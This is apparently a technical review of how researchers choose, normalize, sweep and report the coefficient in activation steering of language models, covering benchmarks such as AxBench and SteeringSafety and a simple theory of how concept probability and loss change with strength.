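# Choosing and Reporting Steering Strength in Language Models

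## What a steering coefficient is and why it has to be chosen

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it generates text, without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. A researcher finds a direction inside the model associated with some behavior, such as flattery, refusal or talk of weddings, and adds a vector pointing in that direction, called the *steering vector*, to the model's internal numbers. The *coefficient*, usually written α, is the number that multiplies this vector before it is added. Papers also call it strength, factor, multiplier or scale. The coefficient has to be large enough to change the text without ruining it, and nobody has a formula that gives the right value in advance. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) describe the choice as "largely heuristic" and conclude that their theory narrows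 the search for a value but does not replace it.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The numbers at any point in its calculation are its *activations*. In GPT-2-XL, an early model that researchers used for some of the first steering work, each token's list has 1,600 numbers.

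The lists pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's list separately. Each part adds its result to the list instead of overwriting it. The running total that passes up through the layers is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

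Steering takes advantage of the running total. Since layers only add, whatever a researcher puts into the stream at layer 13 travels on to the end, together with everything that later layers compute from it. The operation is one line:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient. A negative α pushes the model away from the behavior. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the addition with a fictional model that has one number per token, whereas a real model has hundreds or thousands. In the sentence "I love dogs", the token "I" has the value 20 at layer 6, and the vector for "wedding" has the value 36 at that position. With a coefficient of 1, the sum is 56, and the model continues its calculation from there. With a coefficient of 2, the sum would be 92.

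### Where the vector comes from

The commonest recipe is the *difference in means*. The researcher collects texts that show the behavior and texts that do not, runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each set, and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as grammar and format, and ideally leaves only the behavior. For instance, Taimeskhanov and colleagues had a model write 500 responses that displayed a trait such as joy, and contrasted them with either 500 responses that displayed the opposite or 500 that the model produced from an empty prompt.

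With this recipe, α = 1 moves an activation that starts at the average of the "without" texts to the average of the "with" texts. But a new prompt's activation rarely equals either average, and the length of v depends on which texts the researcher collected. Some papers also add the vector at every token of the prompt, while others add it only at tokens after the prompt, so the same α can mean a different amount of steering in two papers even when the vectors are alike.

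Other vectors are learned through training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The researcher finds a dictionary entry that matches the concept and steers with it. A trained steering vector starts as arbitrary numbers, which an optimizer adjusts until the model produces the wanted text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also lists methods in which a separate network produces the intervention, and methods that adapt their strength as they go. Each of these vectors still needs a coefficient if it is simply added to the activations.

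### Early history

Steering has used a coefficient from the start. In 2023 Turner and colleagues built vectors from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and multiplied the difference by an "injection coefficient". They found the coefficient, usually between 3 and 20, and the layer by a simple grid search. Later that year Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with an average over many. (The published version gives the first author's surname as Rimsky, so later papers often cite it under that name.) Each pair was a multiple-choice question repeated with two different answer letters at the end, one for the behavior and one for its opposite. Panickssery and colleagues also tried a wide range of multipliers at first, but limited the range after seeing larger ones degrade the model's open-ended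 answers. Current work still averages over many pairs and finds the coefficient by trial.

### One vector at three strengths

Turner and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL the opening "I went up to my friend and said". Without steering, the model continued with an apology for not being able to help. They then added a vector made from the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". A coefficient barely above zero changes the next-token probabilities so little that the model would choose much the same words. At a coefficient of 4, the model wrote about an episode of something called *Wedding Season* in fairly readable English. At 100, its output included "I don't know what i n the being of it".

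Steering fails in the same two ways on newer models. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes repetitive output when the strength is too large and a negligible effect when it is too small. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), adding a vector about 3.8% as long as the activation had an effect indistinguishable from noise.

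### Scoring the output

To choose a steering strength, a researcher needs two kinds of scores. A *concept score* measures how strongly the target behavior appears in the output. It may be a count of wedding words, the output of a sentiment classifier, or a grade from another language model. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10. A *quality score* measures something steering may damage, such as fluency, relevance to the instruction, or accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark.

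Reporting only success or only fluency is misleading. When Turner and colleagues steered the OPT model to continue negative film reviews positively, its success rate rose from 0.445 to 0.564, but the disfluency of its output, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model, rose from 9.38 to 20.95. Whether the higher success rate justifies the loss of fluency depends on the use, and the success rate alone doesn't show that fluency fell.

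Many studies therefore merge the scores into one. A common choice is the *harmonic mean*, which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, apply to three judge's grades, each from 0 to 2. For a concept score C and a quality score Q it is

2CQ / (C + Q)

If either score is zero, the product on top is zero and so is the result. (If both are zero the fraction has no value, and the convention is to count it as zero.) The figures below are invented, on the same scale from 0 to 2:

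| Output | Concept | Quality | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Moderately steered | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Broken, but full of the concept | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Here the arithmetic mean is highest when the model is either left unsteered or steered so strongly that it breaks, while the harmonic mean is highest for the one output that partly does both jobs.

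The order of averaging also matters, and two papers could report very different scores for the same pair of answers because of it. Suppose one answer scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 for concept and 2 for quality. Taking the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaging gives 0. Averaging the concept scores and the quality scores first gives 1 for each, and their harmonic mean is 1.

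### Why comparisons turn on the coefficient

A *sweep* runs the steered model at each coefficient on a list and scores every output. Most sweeps vary the layer too. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a study of steering between calm and stormy prose, tried eight strengths for each of 28 vectors and scored all 224 configurations on control and coherence. An *operating point* is a fixed layer and coefficient at which someone uses or reports a method. Most studies choose one operating point per vector, but the *Typhoon* study kept eight and switched among them as the text went on.

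A published comparison of two steering methods usually compares each at one strength, and choosing different strengths can change the result. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) tested several methods over the same range of strengths. On two of its models, raising the strength sharply reduced ODESteer's win rate on UltraFeedback, one of the study's two tasks, while the win rate of contrastive activation addition was steadier and often rose. The study used each baseline's best result from these tests, which is fairer than using one strength for all of them. But most of the strengths it tested came from ranges in the ODESteer paper, which may not suit the other methods.

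Even when one method beats another at every strength tested, the size of its lead can depend on the strength. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering* compared plain addition with a corrected version meant to limit side effects on values other than the target. In one sweep, the corrected version scored higher at all five strengths, but its lead was 7.3 percentage points at a strength of 15 and 21.0 at a strength of 45. The samples were small, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the correction's benefit would look nearly three times as large if only the result at 45 were reported instead of the result at 15.

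Using the same coefficient for every steering method does not make a comparison fair. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark, tunes each method separately. On one small model and one type of hallucination, tuning three ways of deriving a vector gave coefficients of −1, 3 and 1, each at a different layer, with almost equal validation scores of 0.812, 0.818 and 0.818. Any shared coefficient would have differed from the tuned value for at least two of the three.

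Steering is also hard to compare with prompting because a plain instruction usually has no adjustable strength. Turner and colleagues note that activation additions can be "continuously weighted", while a token is either in the prompt or not. Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) on seven behaviors in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. With a multiplier of 1, the target answer was more probable under the vector alone than under the prompt alone on four behaviors, and less probable on three. On corrigibility, the readiness to accept being changed, the two probabilities were close, at 0.83 and 0.79. There is no particular reason to use a multiplier of 1 for this comparison, and a modest change to it could plausibly change how many behaviors favor each method.

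The choice of coefficient can bias a comparison between steering and prompting in either direction. A badly chosen coefficient makes steering look worse than it is. If a team tries ten coefficients and keeps the best, steering has had ten attempts to the prompt's one, and some of the best coefficient's lead will be due to luck. Trying ten prompts as well would make the comparison more even.

### The decisions every study makes

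Researchers who steer a model have to decide what range of coefficients to try, how to pick among them, what data to use for picking, whether to use the same value throughout, and what to report. Some papers discuss all of these decisions and others mention them only briefly, but researchers who use a default are still making a choice.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of vectors that make models more or less sycophantic, is unusually explicit about how it chose coefficients. It tested values from −5000 to 5000 for Gemma and from −500 to 500 for Qwen, whose activations are smaller at the layer in question. It then picked the nonzero coefficient at which a vector's effect, in the expected direction, stood out most from that of random vectors at the same strength.

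Other studies choose the coefficient by different rules. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) uses the setting that gives the strongest trait expression while keeping coherence at 75 or above. *Controllable LLM Reasoning* uses the largest strength that does not cause repetition. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models toward the values of particular countries, uses the coefficient that brings the model's answers closest to those of real survey respondents. These rules reflect different aims for steering, so there is no reason to expect them to give the same value.

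*Playing Devil's Advocate* tuned the coefficient on half of its questions and tested on the other half, because choosing it on the test questions "would inflate the results". The cultural-values study likewise set aside 120 of its 300 training samples to choose the coefficient.

Researchers disagree on whether one coefficient works across settings. Turner and colleagues reported that their settings were stable enough in practice that users need not run a new sweep for each purpose. The cultural-values study warns that a fixed coefficient may steer too little in one setting and too much in another, and selects one separately for each model and country.

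A paper can report scores at a single steering strength or across a whole sweep, as *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) does for coefficients from 1 to 20. Single-strength scores fit in a compact table and make methods easy to rank, but they don't show how close each method was to the strength at which its text becomes incoherent.

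## Setting up the sweep: units, range and number of runs

To set up a sweep, a researcher has to decide what one unit of the coefficient stands for, which values to try, and how many runs to do. The unit affects the other two decisions, because a range of −3 to 3 may be wide for one kind of vector and very narrow for another.

### Why α = 2 means different things in different papers

Steering adds αv to the activation, so the size of the addition is |α| times the length of the vector v. This length, also called the norm and written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Papers differ in how they handle this length before applying α.

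The simplest option is to use the steering vector without normalizing it. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) multiply a raw difference in means by a coefficient α of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10. The length of that difference varies between behaviors, so the same α adds a longer vector for some behaviors than for others.

Raw vectors made by different methods are even harder to compare. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered with both differences in means and probes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to distinguish activations with the concept from those without it, and its weights serve as the steering vector. On Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B, the probe vectors needed coefficients roughly 20 times larger than those for the difference-in-means vectors to have a comparable effect. On Llama-3.2-3B, the probe vectors worked at coefficients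 more than 20 times smaller than on the other two models.

*SteeringSafety* instead divides each vector by its own length, so every vector has length 1 and α is the length added. A given α therefore adds the same length for every behavior, but that length isn't scaled to the size of the model's activations. One of the benchmark's methods also adds vectors at several layers, up to and including the chosen one. If the chosen layer is 10 and the search starts at layer 6, that method steers at layers 6, 8 and 10, and a coefficient of 3 means three additions of length 3.

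Sparse autoencoders provide a natural unit. They give each dictionary entry, or *feature*, a number at every token that measures how strongly the feature is present. AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, scales its vectors by the largest such number observed for the concept. A coefficient of 1 then adds as much of the feature as its strongest observed occurrence, and a coefficient of 2 adds twice that. But the maximum depends on which texts the researcher searched, and a single unusual token can set it.

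Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gives all the vectors at a layer a common length. The study builds vectors for seven behaviors, averages their lengths at each layer, and stretches or shrinks every vector to that average:

ṽ = (m / ‖v‖) · v

Here m is the average length of the seven vectors at the layer. A coefficient of 2 now adds the same length for sycophancy as for refusal, as long as both vectors act at the same layer of the same model. Across layers and models the coefficients are still not comparable, because the activations themselves differ in size. Raj therefore also reports the *relative strength*, written η, which divides the length of the addition by the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer:

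η = |α| · ‖v‖ / mean‖h‖

An η of 0.1 means that the addition is a tenth as long as a typical activation. The numbers below are invented and convert the same raw coefficient into η for two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an activation | 50 | 400 |
| Length of the raw steering vector | 6 | 12 |
| Length added at α = 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Relative strength η at α = 2 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
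| α needed for η = 0.24 | 2 | 8 |

The vector added to model B is longer, but it is smaller relative to the model's activations. The mismatch is larger with a unit-length vector, where α = 2 gives an η of 0.04 in model A and 0.005 in model B. A raw difference in means partly corrects for activation size, because larger activations tend to produce larger differences between averages. Scaling the vector to unit length removes this correction. Activation size is also why *Playing Devil's Advocate* swept a much wider range for Gemma than for Qwen.

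There is some evidence that η measures something useful. Raj took 56 steering settings across four models and checked how much each one worsened the model's predictions of ordinary Wikipedia text. Settings with a larger η usually did more damage, with a rank correlation of 0.82. (A rank correlation compares two orderings, and is 1 when they agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.)

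However, the same η can have different effects at different layers. In another experiment, Raj steered at η = 0.20 at seven depths in each model and measured how far a vector for one behavior shifted the other six. The average shift in probability was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, at least twice the shift at any other depth (0.006 to 0.016). These figures measure side effects, and the target behavior could follow a different pattern, but they are a reason to keep tuning each layer separately even when η is known.

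### Splitting strength into an angle and a length

Adding a vector to an activation turns the activation toward the steering direction and usually lengthens it. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) argues that researchers should control these two changes separately instead of using one coefficient for both.

They measure the angle by its cosine, γ, which is 0 when the activation is at right angles to the steering direction and 1 when the two point the same way. Their formula builds the steered activation y directly:

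y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) · u)

Here r is the original length of the activation, s is the steering direction with length 1, and u is the part of the original activation at right angles to s, also scaled to length 1. The researcher chooses γ, which sets the angle, and β, which multiplies the length. Setting β = 1 leaves the length unchanged.

An ordinary coefficient controls neither quantity exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two tokens both have activations at right angles to s, one of length 10 and the other of length 40, and that steering adds a vector of length 10 to each. The shorter activation ends up at a cosine of 0.71 and grows by 41%. The longer one reaches a cosine of only 0.24 and grows by 3%. To bring every token to the same γ by addition, the coefficient has to vary from token to token. If c is the cosine before steering and the vector has length 1, the geometry gives

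α = r(γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

The required α is proportional to r, the token's own length, so dividing by length, as η does, helps. But η divides by the average length and does not account for c.

How much this matters depends on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths within a layer are fairly similar in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models but vary much more in Gemma. A single α therefore produces more uneven angles in Gemma, and an average length describes its tokens less well. In Llama and Qwen, the first token of the prompt has an unusual length, so η can depend on whether the average includes it.

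Two results support treating angle and length differently. Across seven models and four datasets, classifiers recognized a concept about as well after all activations were scaled to the same length, while classifiers that saw only the length did little better than guessing, so the concept is mostly in the direction. Length still affected text quality. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 improved perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the target behavior moved by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the values of β.

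The study tested β at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. At γ = 0.7 the largest value always gave the best perplexity, so a still larger β might have been better. By the formula above, if an activation starts at a right angle to the steering direction, ordinary addition that brings it to γ = 0.7 also makes it about 1.4 times as long, more than any β in the grid. The study found that such addition often preserved fluency well when the angle was held equal across methods. Searching over both angle and length takes more runs, since four angles and four lengths make 16 settings per layer, while four coefficients make only four. The study also steered at only one layer per model, so the best β at other layers is unknown.

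### Choosing the range

Most researchers still sweep a single coefficient. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, did so for individual sparse-autoencoder features, looking for the smallest coefficient that made a model refuse noticeably more often. Their grid and those of the other studies look similar on paper, but the numbers multiply different things:

| Study | What α multiplies | Values tried |
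|---|---|---|
| *SteeringSafety* | Vector of length 1 | Whole numbers from −3 to 3 |
| Raj | Vector rescaled to the layer's average length | −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 |
| Hundia and colleagues | Raw difference in means | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 |
| Fan and colleagues | Raw difference in means, or raw probe weights | 45 values for the first, 18 for the second |
| Khan and colleagues | Direction of an autoencoder feature | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 |

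Wide spacing between the strengths in a grid makes the recorded values imprecise. Khan and colleagues tested 100 features at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and 88 reached the target, 87 of them at a recorded strength of 2, 3 or 5. A feature recorded at 5 may really need 3.1 or 4.9, and the results don't show which. Wide spacing can also miss a good value. Fan and colleagues found that some concepts go from too little steering to too much within a small range of α, while others have a broad range that works.

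A sweep can also miss a method's best coefficient if the grid is too narrow. If the largest coefficient tried scores best, the score might have kept rising at larger values. Likewise, if the smallest nonzero coefficient scores best, an even smaller one might do better. Missing the best coefficient biases a comparison toward rival methods whose best coefficients fall inside the grid.

*SteeringSafety* shows both patterns. Its appendix reports that the magnitudes selected most often across all methods were 3 and 1, the largest and smallest nonzero magnitudes available. Some of this would happen by chance, since there were only three to choose from. The benchmark's standard setting selected 27 coefficients for explicit bias and two types of hallucination on the three main models. Of these, 13 had a magnitude of 3, seven a magnitude of 2 and seven a magnitude of 1, while random choice would give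 about nine of each.

The pattern is much clearer for intrinsic hallucination, where the model's answer contradicts the text it was given. There, seven of the nine selected coefficients were −3 or 3. Six of the nine were negative, so a grid of only positive values would have missed them.

A limit on side effects can also keep the selected coefficient low. *SteeringSafety* normally discards any setting that changes the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. With this filter, the coefficient selected for one method on intrinsic hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B was 1, with a validation score of 0.493. Without the filter, the coefficient selected for the same method at the same layer was 3, the edge of the grid, with a score of 0.655. A selected value of 1 may therefore mean that weak steering works best, or only that the filter rejected all stronger settings.

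A rough calculation suggests that the grid may have been too narrow. Khan and colleagues report an activation length of about 75 at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, one of the models in *SteeringSafety*. A unit-length vector with a coefficient of 3 would have an η of only 0.04 there. *SteeringSafety* steers this model at earlier layers, where activations are usually shorter, so its real values of η are probably higher. Measuring the activations before the sweep would have been an easy way to check this.

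Khan and colleagues also ran into the end of their grid. They counted a feature as successful if some coefficient up to 20 raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. How many features never got there depended on the model and layer:

| Model and layer | Features tested | Never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 75 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12% |
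| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layers 15 and 23 | 300 | 0% |

The share of features that fall short also depends on the threshold. With a larger autoencoder at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 3% of features fell short when the required rise was 5 points, and 30% did when it was 20 points.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the unsuccessful features at layer 36 need more strength than the grid allowed. They note that a coefficient of −20 reduced refusals, so these features have some effect. However, a longer grid might not have helped, because stronger steering might have produced more broken text instead of more refusals. At a coefficient of 20, many answers had already collapsed into repetition, so the study's refusal detector, which looks for set phrases such as "I cannot", agreed with an independent judge on only half of the answers.

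At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the text broke down so badly that the study excluded the layer from its main analysis. The study's explanation is that the same grid pushed about 2.5 times harder there than at layer 22, because the activation length that scales the push was about 188 instead of 75. This is not fully convincing, because the study's steering formula contains no such scaling, and if the push did grow in proportion to the activations, η would be the same at both layers. Either way, one fixed grid did not suit every layer.

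When the best value is at an edge of the grid, the remedy is to test values beyond that edge or report that a quality limit rules them out. Starting with a few widely spaced coefficients, then refining around the best one that meets a minimum coherence, avoids running a fine grid over a range that turns out to be useless.

### What a sweep costs

The number of generations is the product of everything the sweep varies. AxBench has 500 concepts, and trying 14 factors on 10 instructions for each makes

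500 × 14 × 10 = 70,000

generations for every method at every site, meaning one layer of one model. (The benchmark uses only some of the instructions to choose the factor.) Each output then needs three grades from a judge model, or 210,000 grades in all. Comparing ten methods at one site would take 700,000 generations.

Sweeping over layers multiplies the number of runs again. Hundia and colleagues considered 22 layers and five coefficients, or 110 steered runs for each behavior on each model. With 50 validation questions per run, five behaviors and three models, that is 82,500 answers just to choose the settings. Multiple-choice questions keep this manageable because each answer is a single letter. Long answers take far more compute. Fan and colleagues generated about 1.4 million of them by running 150 concepts on 50 prompts at 63 combinations of method and strength on each of three small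 models. This took roughly a day and a half on 15 GPUs for each pairing of model and method, or about 135 GPU-days in total.

Searching in stages reduces the computation needed for a sweep. Raj first tried every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1 only, then ran the full grid of nine values on the nine layers around the best one. For a model with 32 layers, this comes to at most 145 combinations instead of 288. Raj saved more computation by measuring quality only after fixing the layer, since the model had to answer 4,418 benchmark questions for each coefficient. However, a staged search can miss a layer where steering changes the behavior slightly less but better preserves the model's other abilities.

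### Ranking layers before steering

Hundia and colleagues tested whether the examples used to build a vector already show which layers are worth trying. At each layer, they place every training example on a line that runs in the direction of the steering vector. For an activation a, the position is

κ = 2(a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. This puts the average example without the behavior at −1 and the average example with it at +1. The *separation index*, d′, then compares the gap between the two groups with the spread inside them:

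d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the mean positions of the two groups, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. The gap is always 2 on this scale, so d′ depends only on the spread. If the positions in each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 1, d′ is 2 and many examples fall on the wrong side. Computing d′ requires no extra model runs, because the activations were already collected to build the vector.

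Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviors on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each pair of model and behavior, they compared the full sweep of 110 runs with a 15-run sweep over only the three layers with the highest d′. In multiple choice, the shorter sweep recovered a median of 97% of the full sweep's improvement. A five-run sweep over only the top layer recovered a median of 83%.

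Some results were worse than the medians. On hallucination, the full sweep raised Gemma's rate of behavior-matching answers from 0.32 to 0.96, while the three top layers reached only 0.76. Llama's rate rose from 0.36 to 0.80 with the full sweep and to 0.66 with the three top layers. Each test set had 50 questions, so these gaps amount to 10 answers for Gemma and 7 for Llama.

In open-ended writing, the usefulness of d′ depended on which activations went into the vector:

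| Activations used to build the vector | Top layer, 5 runs | Top three layers, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens of the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response begins | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

These figures are again medians of the improvement recovered. With vectors from the last token of the response, steering at the three top-ranked layers raised Qwen's hallucination score from 0.13 to only 0.19, while the best layer reached 0.48. Even with vectors averaged over the whole response, Llama's survival-instinct score was only 0.50, when 0.76 was possible. A researcher who relies on d′ would not notice such a failure without testing some of the other layers.

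The index also doesn't narrow the range of coefficients. Hundia and colleagues still tried all five at each layer they kept. The index would therefore save no runs in a sweep like AxBench's, which fixes the layer in advance.

### Predicting the result from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues' SteerBoost method reduces the computation needed to test each coefficient. It is based on the idea that the first few tokens of a steered answer show whether the steering will work, so the full answer doesn't have to be generated and judged each time.

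For each candidate strength, SteerBoost generates up to six tokens with the steered model, then runs the same tokens through the model without steering. Since the text is identical, any difference between the two sets of activations comes from the steering. SteerBoost measures how large the difference is, how closely it follows the steering vector, and how it changes over later tokens and layers. A set of decision trees uses these measurements to predict whether the steering will be too weak, successful, or too strong. The first two tokens account for more than 75% of the information the trees use.

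The researcher then ranks the strengths by predicted chance of success, generates full answers at the most promising ones, and stops as soon as a judge accepts an answer. With up to 20 full answers per prompt, this method found a working strength about 98% as often as testing all 45 strengths, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

Part of that reduction in tokens requires no prediction. Trying the strengths from weakest to strongest and stopping at the first success also finds every case that the exhaustive search finds. SteerBoost used about 40% as many tokens as this method, which implies that the weakest-to-strongest search used a little over a quarter of the exhaustive total.

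SteerBoost also needs a lot of training data up front. It was trained on 120 concepts, 30 prompts and 45 strengths per model, which is up to 162,000 full answers labeled by a judge, more than twice AxBench's 70,000. A team would have to use it on many new concepts before it saved more work than its training required.

The predictions are least reliable for successful steering, the outcome that matters most. The classifier recognized at least 87% of the cases with too much steering, but mistook between 20% and 37% of the successes for too little steering. Its average score across the three outcomes, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.7 on new ones for difference-in-means vectors, but only 0.65 to 0.69 on new concepts for probe vectors. All three models had at most 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on larger ones.

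### Predicting the strength a feature needs

Khan and colleagues tried to estimate the required strength before generating any text. Some feature directions have many close neighbors in the autoencoder's dictionary. Steering with one of these features also pushes the model along the neighboring directions, so a smaller coefficient should be enough if the neighbors are related to the same behavior.

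The study measured crowding by the cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbor, and by the average cosine with its 50 nearest neighbors. It compared both measures with the smallest coefficient that raised refusals by 10 points. The strongest result was at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the average cosine had a rank correlation of −0.55 with that coefficient, so crowded features tended to need smaller coefficients. The neighbors of easy-to-steer features were also about 3.4 times more aligned with refusal than the neighbors of hard-to-steer features, which fits the proposed explanation.

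In one setting on Gemma-2-2B, crowding, measured by the average cosine, predicted the required strength better than a quick trial run at a coefficient of 1. The average cosine had a rank correlation of −0.44 with the required strength, compared with −0.34 for the change in refusals in the trial run.

But these correlations only help rank features. When used to predict the coefficient itself, the same measurements explained almost none of its variation, partly because the grid had so few values. A researcher could use crowding to decide which features to try first, but would still have to sweep each one. The whole procedure also requires model runs, because the study first used the model to select features that were active on relevant prompts and affected its output.

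The relationship between crowding and the strength needed was weaker in other models and disappeared in some settings. On Llama-3.1-8B the correlations were between −0.16 and −0.27. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where the text had collapsed, there was no clear relationship. On Qwen3-8B the correlation was close to zero among the features that responded. When the study included those that never reached the threshold, crowded features appeared harder to steer instead of easier. All of these experiments increased refusal, so it is unknown whether crowding predicts the strength needed to suppress refusal or to steer other behaviors.

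## How behavior and quality change as strength rises

A sweep produces one curve for the concept score and another for the quality score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what shapes to expect in a simplified language model, then looked for them in real models. Their theory predicts the probabilities of single words and the model's overall loss well, but it predicts less well the concept scores that judges give to whole texts, which often rise and then fall.

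### The simplified model

The simplified model, which has no layers or attention, stores one vector h for each text in its training data. It multiplies h by a matrix to get a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

A concept in this model is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. The paper's example is a vocabulary of nine letters with three concepts: lowercase, uppercase and Greek. Each training text contains tokens from only one concept. The next token may come from any concept, but every token is more probable after a text of its own concept than after a text of another. The paper assumes perfect training, so the language model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data.

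The least realistic assumption is that a concept is a set of tokens. A concept like honesty can't be reduced to a list of words, and real prompts mix many concepts, as the paper acknowledges. The assumption of perfect training is more plausible, at least for data this simple. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained such a model to a loss of 1.3318, when the lowest possible value was about 1.3317.

The steering vector v is a difference in means between texts of the target concept and an equal number of other texts. Since the logits depend linearly on h, adding αv to h adds αM to each token's logit, where M is a fixed number for that token:

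M = (average log-probability after the target texts) − (average log-probability after the other texts)

The paper calls M the token's *log-odds*. If a token is ten times as probable after the target texts as after the others, its M is log 10, or about 2.3. The softmax takes exponentials, so adding αM to a logit multiplies the token's probability by exp(αM). Dividing by the new total makes the probabilities sum to 1 again:

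p(z, α) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

Here p(z) is the unsteered probability of token z, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. Under the paper's assumptions, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

### Three tokens at four strengths

Suppose there are only three tokens, with unsteered probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and log-odds of 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives:

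| α | First token (M = 2) | Second token (M = 1) | Third token (M = 0) | Average M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.92 |

The second token belongs to the target concept, but its probability rises only until α is about 1.04 and then falls. Probability initially shifts from the third token to the second, then from the second token to the first, whose multiplier grows faster.

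The last column gives the average of M over the three tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. A token gains probability while its M is above this average and loses probability once the average passes it. The average always rises with α because steering moves probability toward tokens with higher M. So each token's probability peaks once, except that tokens with the highest M never stop rising and tokens with the lowest M never stop falling. Tokens outside the target concept have lower M than those inside it, so they peak at smaller α.

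The probability of the whole concept follows a simpler curve. If the first two tokens make up the target concept, their combined probability at the four strengths is 0.20, 0.56, 0.89 and 0.98. At α = −1 and −2 it is 0.06 and 0.02. Plotted against α, these values form an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept's probability always increases with α in their model. The probability of a concept that contains neither the highest-M nor the lowest-M tokens approaches zero at both extremes.

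*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives an S-shaped curve from different assumptions. It treats concepts as nearly perpendicular directions in the model, and derives that the log odds of one concept over another rise linearly with strength, so equal steps in strength multiply the odds by the same factor. If each step triples the odds, a concept that starts at odds of 1 to 27 rises from a probability of 4% to 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 96% over six steps. The probability rises by 25 points per step in the middle and by only 6 at either end.

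The paper's last result for the simplified model concerns *cross-entropy*, the loss that training minimizes. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Near α = 0, steering increases it by approximately

ΔCE ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the next token, averaged over texts. There is no term proportional to α, because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum. In the three-token example the variance is 0.41. The exact increase in loss is 0.0021 at α = 0.1 and 0.0089 at α = 0.2, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the damage.

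### Why the loss levels off in real transformers

In the simplified model, the loss grows without limit as α increases. Once the first token in the example has nearly all the probability, each further unit of α adds about 1.7 to the loss.

Real transformers behave differently because they normalize the activation, rescaling it to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward part and again before computing the logits. Suppose an activation has length 50, and a steering vector of length 10 lies at a right angle to it. Steering at α = 5 turns the activation by 45 degrees, and α = 50 turns it by 84 degrees. After rescaling, the activation steered at α = 50 points almost entirely along the steering vector.

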